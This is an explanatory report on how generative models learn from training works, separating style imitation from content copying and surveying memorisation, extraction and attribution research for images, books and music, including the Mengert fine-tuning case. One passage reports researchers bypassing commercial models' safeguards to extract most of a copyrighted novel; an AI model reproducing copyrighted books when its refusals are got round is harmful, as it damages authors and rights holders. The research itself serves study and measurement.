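# Style imitation and content copying in generative models, and what each means for attribution

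## What generative models take from the works they learn from

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text, music or video after training on a large collection of existing works. Image generators turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture; language models continue a piece of text. Developers gather much of the training material from the public internet, often without asking the people who made it. In content copying, an output reproduces the particular expression of one identifiable training work, in whole or in substantial part. In style imitation, an output shares the recurring manner of a body of works without reproducing any one of them. Training-data attribution is any method that links an output to the training works behind it. How much these methods can trace depends on what the model retains from training.

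### Learning to remove noise

Training is arithmetic, so every work must first be converted to numbers. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) represents a colour image as a grid with three values at each point, for red, green and blue, and a stereo recording as a two-column table of sound samples. A small image of 512 by 512 points takes 786,432 numbers.

A generative model is a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives a simple example: a formula that predicts a company's sales as 2 times its advertising spending plus 5,000. The parameters are 2 and 5,000. They start out little better than random, so the predictions are poor. The loss is a single number that measures how poor they are, in this case the average squared gap between predicted and actual sales. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss,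 and might arrive at 50 times advertising spending plus 7,500.

A neural network follows the same scheme with up to billions of parameters, or weights. Nobody can solve for that many directly, so the training program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were adjusted slightly on its own. The program then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another batch of examples.

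Stable Diffusion, the image generator that figures in much of the research on artists' styles, is a diffusion model, which means that it learned by removing noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this kind of training could yield high-quality images, and their training loop is short. The program takes an image x from the training set, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and draws a field of random noise ε of the same size as the image. It then mixes the two:

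noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a depends on the noise level. It is close to 1 at the lightest level, where the picture is almost intact, and close to 0 at the heaviest, where almost nothing of it remains. At a = 0.25 the picture enters at half strength and the noise at about 87 percent. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and its output is an estimate of ε. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

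loss = ‖ε − estimate of ε‖²

Training then takes one gradient step and repeats the process with another image. Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the picture, because subtracting either one from the noisy image recovers the other. The model can improve at this task only if its parameters come to reflect what the training pictures look like. This matters most at high noise levels, where the input contains little information about the picture.

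*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion. The method reduces the computation needed for training by first compressing each image into a much smaller grid of numbers and adding the noise there. It also feeds a numerical form of the caption into the network's intermediate layers, so the noise estimate depends on the words as well as on the noisy image. If pictures captioned with an illustrator's name have something in common, using the name lowers the loss, so the model learns to use it.

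To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it and adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise. This cycle repeats at lower and lower noise levels until an image is left. The program uses no training pictures at this stage, so anything the output takes from the training works comes through the network's parameters.

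Stable Diffusion's parameters are far too small to hold all the images it was trained on. The Copyright Office records a training set of two billion captioned images, and *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) mentions a model file of 4 gigabytes, which comes to about two bytes per image. That figure is an average, so the parameters could still hold a great deal about a few works and next to nothing about the rest. A model has memorised a training work if it has stored the work well enough that someone can reproduce it from the model.

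### Predicting the next token

Language models are trained by the same method on a different task. The program splits a text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually comes next. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 20 percent gives a loss of about 1.6, and 90 percent gives about 0.1.

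The Copyright Office illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". One gradient step on it makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few". A step on a Lemony Snicket book, where "sights" follows the same three words, makes "sights" more probable and "people" less. After many such steps, the model divides the probability among several continuations. After "Twinkle twinkle", however, most texts continue with "little star", so that phrase gets nearly all of the probability. The same procedure has produced a loose regularity of English in the first case and a verbatim line in the second. The loss does not distinguish a pattern found across a million texts from a single text repeated many times.

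Some music models also work this way, using tokens that stand for short stretches of sound, while others use diffusion. A single work's influence on a model depends on the size of the training collection. Rightsify, a music licensing company, told the Copyright Office that a rudimentary model needs as few as 1,000 songs and a commercially viable one at least a million.

### Embeddings and fine-tuning

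The network represents tokens, captions and images as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Items that the model treats alike have similar lists. In language models, each token's embedding has between 768 and 16,384 numbers, according to Brando's 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*.

Image generators rely on embeddings to connect words with pictures. *Elements of Style* (Sobel 2024) describes how a component of these systems learns to match images with captions. Training raises a similarity score between each image and its own caption and lowers the score for every wrong pairing. The network learns which features to use without being told, and a person may not be able to name them. Sobel illustrates the effect by blending two images. Averaging their raw pixels produces what looks like one picture laid over the other,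 while averaging their encoded versions and decoding the result produces a single coherent picture somewhere between the two. A model can therefore pick up whatever one artist's pictures have in common, even where critics, or the artist, would struggle to describe it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The gradient steps are the same as before, but they now come repeatedly from a handful of works. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) needed only three to five images of a subject, such as a particular cat, which they tied to a made-up identifier word. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the loss in this method has two parts. One trains the network to reconstruct the supplied images when the prompt contains the identifier. The other preserves its ability to draw ordinary cats, so that it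 does not lose what it could do before. The method works for styles as well as subjects. Baio fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for about 40 cents.

### One illustrator, three outputs

An invented example will serve from here on. An illustrator has 200 pictures in the training set of an image model. Of these, 199 appear once each. The remaining one, a poster for a film festival, appears 100 times, because shops, blogs and news sites all posted it and the developer's software collected every copy. In each pass through the training set the poster contributes to the gradient 100 times, and each of the other pictures once. Later, users of the finished model obtain three outputs:

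- **Output A** is a near duplicate of the poster.
- **Output B** is a new scene, one the illustrator never drew, in the illustrator's manner.
- **Output C** is a generic picture, a bowl of apples on a table, with nothing of the illustrator about it that anyone can see.

When people ask who a generative model's output is from, they may be asking what it resembles, what caused it, or who deserves credit or payment for it.

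Resemblance is how similar an output and a training work are under some measure, regardless of the cause. Anyone who has both pictures can judge it without access to the model. Output A resembles the poster. Output B shares something with most of the 200 pictures but is not close to any one of them. Output C resembles thousands of pictures by thousands of people.

A work in the training set influences an output to the extent that the model would have behaved differently without that work. Likeness is only partial evidence of influence. If the training set also includes pictures by 20 imitators of the illustrator, output B may owe its style mostly to them. A picture the illustrator draws after training has ended may happen to look like output B, but it cannot have influenced that output. Works can also influence an output without any visible likeness, as when photographs of wet streets affect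 how the model paints reflections in a scene that looks like none of those photographs. Brando notes that an output that seems familiar may blend many training works rather than correspond to any particular one.

No record exists that would settle the causal question. Brando compares training to stretching a rubber sheet in many dimensions, where every training example exerts a small pull. The finished sheet has a definite shape, but the shape does not show which example pulled where. Brando gives three reasons for this: training takes the examples in random batches, so the path that the parameters follow depends on the order; no part of the system records which works mattered to which output; and each parameter absorbs small adjustments from a great many works. The poster's 100 copies and the photographs of apples all end up in the same parameters.

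Credit and payment depend on what people owe one another, which neither a likeness nor a causal link can settle alone. If the festival owns the poster, money for output A might go to the festival and credit to the illustrator. For output B, some people will think the illustrator deserves something because the style is hers, even if the imitators' pictures had most of the influence in training, while others will think that nobody owns a style. A very large number of works each had a slight influence on output C, perhaps including the illustrator's 200, and any single share may be too small to be worth paying.

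### The Mengert case

These distinctions became a practical matter for Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, in October 2022. She learned by email of a Reddit post in which a user called MysteryInc152 offered a version of Stable Diffusion that he had fine-tuned on 32 of her illustrations with DreamBooth. Anyone could download it and imitate her style by typing "holliemengert artstyle" in the prompt. Sobel opens his article with the case, and Baio interviewed both Mengert and the user, Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada. Kalu had first encountered Mengert's work when he helped another user whose attempt to fine-tune a model on it had been disappointing. His own training run took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars.

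The outputs were new pictures, and none duplicated Mengert's own. Observers disagreed about how much they resembled her work. Sobel found the results striking and saw an overall aesthetic similarity despite obvious differences in composition. Mengert said of the characters, "I didn't see myself in it." She thought the model had reproduced brush textures and some colours and shapes, which she considers the surface of the art, but not the expressive characters that get an illustrator hired. Both judgements can be right, because they concern different features of the pictures.

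The causal question was easier to answer here than usual, because Kalu had a list of the 32 illustrations and this version of the model would not exist without them. But they account for only part of any output. The fine-tuned model inherited its ability to draw a princess or a forest from Stable Diffusion, which learned it from many other people's pictures.

The two differed most over credit. Kalu told Baio that he had used Mengert's name because the training pictures came from a single artist, and he did not want to seem to be "obscuring their influence". Mengert found the use of her name the most invasive part, since it tied her to pictures that she had not made and did not think looked like hers. She would have refused permission if he had asked. She could not have granted it for many of the training pictures anyway, because she had made them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random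 House, who owned them. Any payment for using those illustrations might therefore have gone to the clients, even though the model carried Mengert's name.

After Baio passed on Mengert's reaction, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she had no affiliation with it. The note appears on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The page still gives her name as the correct token to type.

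## When a model reproduces a particular work

Kalu's model produced new pictures, but output A, the near duplicate of the festival poster, repeats an existing one. Researchers have measured this kind of copying for several years, and their results range from almost none to nearly all of a book. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and between works. The rest arises because research groups count different things as copies and look for them in different places.

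### Memorisation, extraction and near-duplicates

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, a property of the model, from extraction, in which someone prompts the model and it outputs the memorised material. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can hold material that no practical prompt brings out, so a failed attempt at extraction does not show that the model never stored the work.

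Few outputs match their source in every pixel or every comma, so a study also needs a rule for near-duplicates. Such a rule consists of a distance and a tolerance. For text, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, treat a passage s as part of the training data if the data contain any passage y of the same length with

d(y, s) ≤ ε

where d is the chosen distance and ε the tolerance. With ε at 0, only an exact match counts.

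For images, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used the distance

√( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

where a and b are two images, each a list of n values scaled to run from 0 to 1. They counted an output as a copy at a distance of 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The measure breaks down on plain pictures. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, outputs showing nothing but blue sky came within 0.05 of training images they had not copied. There the researchers asked instead whether an output was abnormally close to one training image, compared with its distance to the 50 nearest.

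Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, use a looser definition, under which an output replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as a flip or a crop. The rest of the picture can be new.

### The first counts for images

Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from a set of 12 million training images, had Stable Diffusion generate a picture from each, and searched the 12 million for the closest match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 in embedding similarity, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group. The 1.88 percent counts suspected copies rather than confirmed ones. It also omits copies of images outside the set they searched, which held less than 0.6 percent of the model's training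 images.

None of the 9,000 outputs matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. Certain phrases were more likely to produce copying. For example, when a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20 percent of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training set.

Nasr and colleagues looked for the worst case instead of the typical one. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, for a total of 175 million. They recovered 94 training images by the 0.15 rule. Near copies identified by eye brought the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. More than half showed a recognisable person, and 14 percent were logos or posters.

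Both groups found that copied images tended to have many duplicates in the training data. In Somepalli and colleagues' study, training images that closely matched an output appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. Nasr and colleagues succeeded mostly with images that appeared at least 100 times, like the festival poster in the invented example, but they had deliberately searched among duplicates. Even 100 copies of an image made up less than one in a million training examples.

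Duplication explains only part of why models copy. Somepalli and colleagues trained small models on 300 and 3,000 photographs of celebrities, sets unlikely to contain duplicates, and both models copied. A model trained on the full collection produced similar faces but no exact copies. They also note that repeating every image 1,000 times would change nothing if the number of training steps stayed the same. A work is at risk of being copied when it receives many gradient steps relative to the rest, which can happen when the collection is small or duplication is uneven.

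Removing duplicates only partly prevents copying. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The number of training images reproduced among about a million outputs fell from 1,280 to 986. Copying also depends on the model. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 least like the others, all of which appeared only once. In the same test, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images.

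### Recent image models

Later research has mostly examined the conditions under which copying appears. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1. At first the loss fell on both training and held-out images, so the model was learning something general. Later the two losses diverged. By the end of training, the similarity between outputs and their nearest training images had doubled, and some outputs were plain replicas. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) reports that, as in earlier work on images, more training data reduced memorisation in models that generate three-dimensional objects, and larger models memorised more.

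A famous picture is not necessarily easy to recover from a model. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh and compared each output with the real painting. The vast majority of outputs were far from duplicates.

These experiments show what raises or lowers the rate, but they do not measure it in today's commercial image generators. Outsiders would struggle to do so because, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) observes, earlier extraction methods relied on help such as known captions or access to the training set, which most companies do not publish.

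### Books in open-weight models

For language models the standard test takes 100 tokens from a work, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, computed how likely the exact continuation was. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given everything before it:

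p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products are usually tiny. Even if the model gave every token a 90 percent chance, p would be only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted when p was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token.

They applied the test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The other half included popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. A new passage began every ten characters, so a novel the length of *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. The table shows, for each of two books, the share of the text in passages that the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

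| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
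| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so training on a book does not determine whether a model memorises it. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised a few books almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

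Prompt length also changed the results. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B reached about 12.5 percent coverage with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. For a novel published after the model's training had ended, however, no prompt length produced a match outside the copyright notice and popular quotations, which makes coincidence a very poor explanation for the high figures.

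### Books in commercial models

Companies add safeguards to the models they sell, including filters and training to refuse certain requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They measured the share of each book that a model reproduced, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that came in the same order as in the book.

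The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored more of the book than the 4.0 percent, about 3,200 words, that this procedure recovered. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. A novel published at the end of July 2025 again served as a control, and none of the models could continue it.

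These figures show that large-scale copying was possible. They can't be used to rank the four products or estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a copy, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most.

### How long a match has to be

A dispute in 2026 was about how long a match must be to count. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that commercial models fine-tuned on other books could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. It counted every word in a book that fell within a matching run of five or more words in any of the 100 outputs generated for each excerpt.

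Cooper objected that five words are too few. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a competent writer of English will produce short phrases like "two cups on the table" without having memorised them. Pooling adds to the problem because every output is another chance for a short match. A book of 300 excerpts gives 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself.

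A breakdown by Liu and colleagues partly supports each position. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 percent of the covered words, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6 percent. But with one model, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some books are heavily memorised, but not the use of the headline percentages as a general measure of memorisation.

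A more principled approach compares the training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues score both the same way and accept a claim of memorisation only if the training passage scores higher than nearly all the unseen ones. With 999 unseen passages and a tolerated error rate of 1 percent, the training passage must score above the tenth highest of them. On Wikipedia text, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token continuations about 24 percent as often as those from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copies at that length would be false positives.

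The same comparison shows that the 0.1 percent threshold for books misses a great deal of memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages, even probabilities of 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ were higher than expected for text the model had not seen. The model had memorised such passages in a measurable sense, although nobody could obtain them by repeated prompting. The researchers therefore call a passage "extractable" only if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it.

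Exact matching errs in the opposite direction, because it can miss a long copy in which a few words have changed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract verbatim.

### Music

Copying music can mean copying the recording or the composition. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), an audit of a music generator, covers both. The generator produces stems, the separate parts of a track such as the bass or the drums, to fit material it receives as input. A generated stem counts as memorised if it reproduces, "in recording or in composition", a training stem that was not in its input. Here, too, most of the confirmed matches came from recordings that the dataset listed more than once.

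*YuE* (2025), which introduces a song generator, compares 1,200 training examples with songs that the model generated from a 30-second extract and the original lyrics. The top 1 percent of scores on a melody-sensitive similarity measure were well below those of known cover versions, and the paper concludes that the model recombines patterns and does not memorise whole songs. A score computed over entire songs could still miss a copied phrase of a few seconds.

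Other researchers have found copying at that smaller scale. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) summarises work in which Meta's MusicGen model returned exact or near-exact fragments when prompted with a training sample. In another experiment, inaudible watermarks in the training audio reliably reappeared in the output. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers measure memorisation. It also reports that comparing spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time, detects memorisation more reliably than comparing embeddings. No figure for music is yet comparable to the book results.

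### Parts, templates, characters and tunes

Content copying includes the reproduction of a substantial part of a work, but a distance between whole images is poorly suited to finding parts. Suppose an output takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, unrelated one. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality:

d(car photo, tree photo) ≤ d(output, car photo) + d(output, tree photo)

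The two photographs are so different that the output cannot be close to both, so the rule must miss at least one of the borrowings. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing images piece by piece and keeping the highest score. The sofa then correctly counts as a copy, because it is a particular sofa from a particular photograph, while a patch of plain sky would not count. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation of part of an image is harder to detect and prevent than memorisation of a whole image.

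The sofa is also an example of a recurring template. Online shops may use one photograph of a room to advertise hundreds of prints, changing only the picture on the wall. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) uses the term "template verbatims" for outputs that reproduce a training image largely intact while some region varies. Webster found them even in models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Because advertisements with different prints are not identical images, a filter may keep them all, leaving the room in the training data hundreds of times. The fixed part is a copy if it is distinctive, like the photographed room, but not if it is a layout that anyone might use, such as a title above a centred portrait.

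A named character in a new pose is harder to classify. Suppose 60 of the illustrator's 200 pictures show the same fox in a red coat, and a user generates a picture of it riding a bicycle, which she never drew. The fox is more specific than a style, because another artist could draw it in a different manner, but no single picture is the source. Existing studies leave such cases out. Nasr and colleagues did not count a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama as a copy, because its distance from every training image was above 0.3. Ahmed and colleagues excluded new prose that reused a novel's plot and character names. The fox on a bicycle is not a copy of a work under the definition of content copying, though the law may protect the character. If the fox appeared only on the festival poster, its face and coat would be a substantial part of one identifiable picture, and the new pose would not change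 that.

A model that arranges a known tune for string quartet has copied the composition but not any recording of it. Software that compares sound waves may find no match, but software for recognising cover versions can detect the tune.

### Finding the source of a copy

Copies are the easiest outputs to attribute. A search through the training data yields a candidate source, and a person can check it by looking, listening or comparing text. Neither step requires access to the model's parameters. For output A, the search would return the poster.

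If the training data contains 100 copies of a work, a search for matches would return all of them. A match identifies the work but not which copy the model learned from, and removing any one copy would change little. With text, the model may even have learned a passage from a different work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced a few passages, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Obama, both of which the book quotes. A string match would have pointed to Coates's book, although the model had probably learned the lines elsewhere.

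Long passages can help narrow down where a model's text came from. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections of more than 8 trillion tokens for the text they had extracted. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words were not in either collection, while 80 of the 81 books were available in pirated libraries. This suggests that the models had trained on complete books, but an exact search misses reformatted copies, and the developers have not disclosed their training sets.

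When the training data are open, the search can cover all of them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response from the OLMo models with all of their training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. An index stores the training text in sorted order, much like a dictionary, so the tool can find a phrase without reading the whole collection. The tool first finds the longest stretches of the response that occur verbatim in the data. It keeps those with the least common wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

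In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the manner of Tolkien that contained the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". The tool found the phrase in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The model may have learned it there, or from anywhere else fans repeat it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output. The limit of ten documents can also exclude the original. If a passage appears in 100 documents, one of which is the original, a random selection of ten will include the original only one time in ten.

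Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many programs share, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first.

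## What style is and how its imitation is measured

A search of the training data would find no match for output B, the new scene in the illustrator's style, because it reproduces none of her 200 pictures. Showing that it imitates her requires comparing it with what her pictures have in common. That comparison requires a definition of style and a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on either.

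### Texture, constancy and recognition

Much of the technical work goes back to a 2015 method by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, which treats style as texture. The method runs a picture through a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network has a number of channels, and each channel responds to one kind of feature, such as an orange patch or a curved stroke, wherever it occurs. The Gram matrix of a layer has one entry for every pair of channels:

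Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the response of channel i at position m in the picture. In the plain reading of *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016), an entry shows how often two features appear together. Suppose a layer has only two channels, for orange and for curved strokes, and four positions:

| Picture | Orange | Curved strokes | Rows of the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
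| P | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (2, 2) and (2, 2) |
| Q | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
| R | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | (2, 2) and (2, 2) |

P and Q have equal amounts of orange and of curved strokes, but only P's strokes are orange, so the off-diagonal entries of their Gram matrices differ. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) gives the style loss as the sum of the squared differences between two such matrices, divided by a number that depends on the size of the layer. For P and Q that is 8 divided by 64, or 0.125. R has its orange strokes in different places from P but has the same matrix, because summing over positions discards spatial information, as *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) points out. To render a photograph in the style of a painting, the program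 starts from noise and adjusts it until the image's Gram matrices match the painting's and its responses in higher layers match the photograph's.

A Gram matrix therefore describes the surface of one picture and leaves out its composition. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared several measures with human ratings of style transfer on 878 pairs of pictures and found no correlation between the Gram loss and the ratings.

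Another definition of style is based on what stays constant across an artist's works. Moayeri and colleagues, who build on Sobel's legal analysis, treat style as a set of elements that often occur together in a body of work, even if other artists use each element separately. About 40 percent of the artists they studied use simple colours, for example, but only about 15 percent combine them with impressionism in the same works.

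Style imitation can also be measured by whether viewers recognise the style. In *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues define style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. Untrained viewers are not very good at recognising an artist's style. When 30 people had to choose which of four pictures was by the same artist as a sample, they did worse than all but one of the programs in the study. People also disagree about how to describe style. Moayeri and colleagues had three people judge whether a descriptive term fitted a painting, and all three agreed in only 51 percent of cases.

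If style is what stays constant or what people recognise, it belongs to a set of works rather than to a single work. Suppose the festival poster has a purple sky. To tell whether the illustrator habitually paints purple skies or chose the colour for that festival, a viewer has to look at her other 199 pictures. The viewer also has to look at other artists' work, because a feature that everyone uses does not distinguish her from them. A measure of style therefore needs a collection of the artist's works and a collection of other artists' works to compare them with, and its result can change when either collection changes.

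### Comparing pictures by style

General-purpose embeddings tend to group pictures by subject. They commonly come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Searching CLIP embeddings for images similar to a picture of a dog often returns other dogs, whatever their style.

Somepalli and colleagues trained an alternative, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD). They searched the captions of 12 million images for the names of artists, media and movements, which they used as tags. After removing duplicates and overly common terms, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 tags. Starting from CLIP's image encoder, they trained the network to give pictures more similar embeddings if they shared a tag and less similar ones if they did not. They also trained it to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. Networks that recognise objects usually learn from blurred and recoloured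 copies, so they come to ignore colour and texture. For CSD, the researchers only flipped, rotated and resized the copies, which preserved colour and texture.

The test of CSD used 80,096 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. For each of 16,006 works, CSD picked the most similar one among the remaining 64,090. The match was by the same artist in 64.56 percent of cases, compared with 59.4 percent for the best version of CLIP and 25.9 percent for Gram matrices. Many of the errors were mix-ups between painters of the same movement, such as Monet and Sisley or Picasso and Braque.

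The researchers scored each generated image by comparing it with the average embedding of the artist's works. After inspecting images in the styles of 96 artists, they suggested treating a style as absent below a score of 0.5 and present above 0.8. Stable Diffusion 2.1's imitations of Georges Seurat scored high. Its imitations of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, scored low, although version 1.4 had captured his style. The researchers later learned that his work was reportedly missing from version 2.1's training data.

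A high score shows that a picture is close to an artist's work, but it may be just as close to someone else's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checks for this using authentic works. Let w be the median similarity between two works by the same artist, and c the median similarity between that artist's works and those of the closest competitor. The discrimination gap is

gap = w − c

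and it should be positive. For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai it is 0.449 − 0.534 = −0.085, so his pictures are typically closer to those of Tōshūsai Sharaku than to one another. Of the 89 artists in Frochte's collection, 20 had a negative gap. The number is more reliable than the list of names, because the collection has only 10 to 27 works per artist and the gap was clearly below zero for just three of them.

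The same problem appeared in generated images. CSD ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 images across four artists with a positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 across four artists with a negative gap. An average CSD score over many artists can therefore combine near-perfect results with near-total failures.

Other researchers have found further weaknesses in CSD. *World Editing* (2026) used it to judge whether new textures matched a video game's art style. CSD's score for agreement with the majority of human judges was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, while another measure scored 0.66. *MegaStyle* (2026) traces the weaknesses to the coarse tags, since pictures that share an artist or a movement can look very different.

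Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2024), in *IntroStyle*, avoid tags altogether by taking their features from Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself. The program adds a little noise to a picture, passes it through the denoising network without a prompt and reads the channels of an intermediate layer. For each channel it keeps only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the responses across the picture. The distance between pictures A and B is then

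distance² = Σ (μ_A − μ_B)² + Σ (σ_A − σ_B)²

summed over all channels. In the WikiArt test, IntroStyle found a work by the same artist 88.7 percent of the time. The features seem to matter more than the formula, because Gram matrices computed from the same layer reached 86.9 percent. Stable Diffusion may have seen many of these paintings in training, however, and that could have inflated both results.

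IntroStyle's lead was much smaller on generated pictures. Kumar and colleagues wrote two kinds of prompt based on well-known works by 25 artists. One hinted at the style without naming the artist, and the other described only the content. A good measure should rank pictures made from the style prompts as closer to the original work. Average precision over the top five was 0.823 for IntroStyle, 0.794 for CLIP and 0.700 for CSD.

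### Identifying the artist from the imitation

Imitation can also be measured by testing whether a classifier, given only the picture, can identify the artist named in the prompt. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose 70 living artists who publish or sell their work online and had more than 100 images each in the training data. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with "Artwork from" and the artist's name, then used CLIP to compare each picture with the 70 names and three generic descriptions such as "Digital Artwork". The closest of these 73 labels was correct for 81.0 percent of the pictures. With random names instead of the artists' names, it was correct for 8.6 percent, and guessing would give 1.4 percent.

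The 81.0 percent may partly reflect associations that the two models share. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP to read its prompts, so both models may associate an artist's name with the same features, whether or not the artist uses them. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) raises this concern about image generators in general. Moayeri and colleagues found that when CLIP was used to match images to artists' names, it did poorly on real art and well on generated art.

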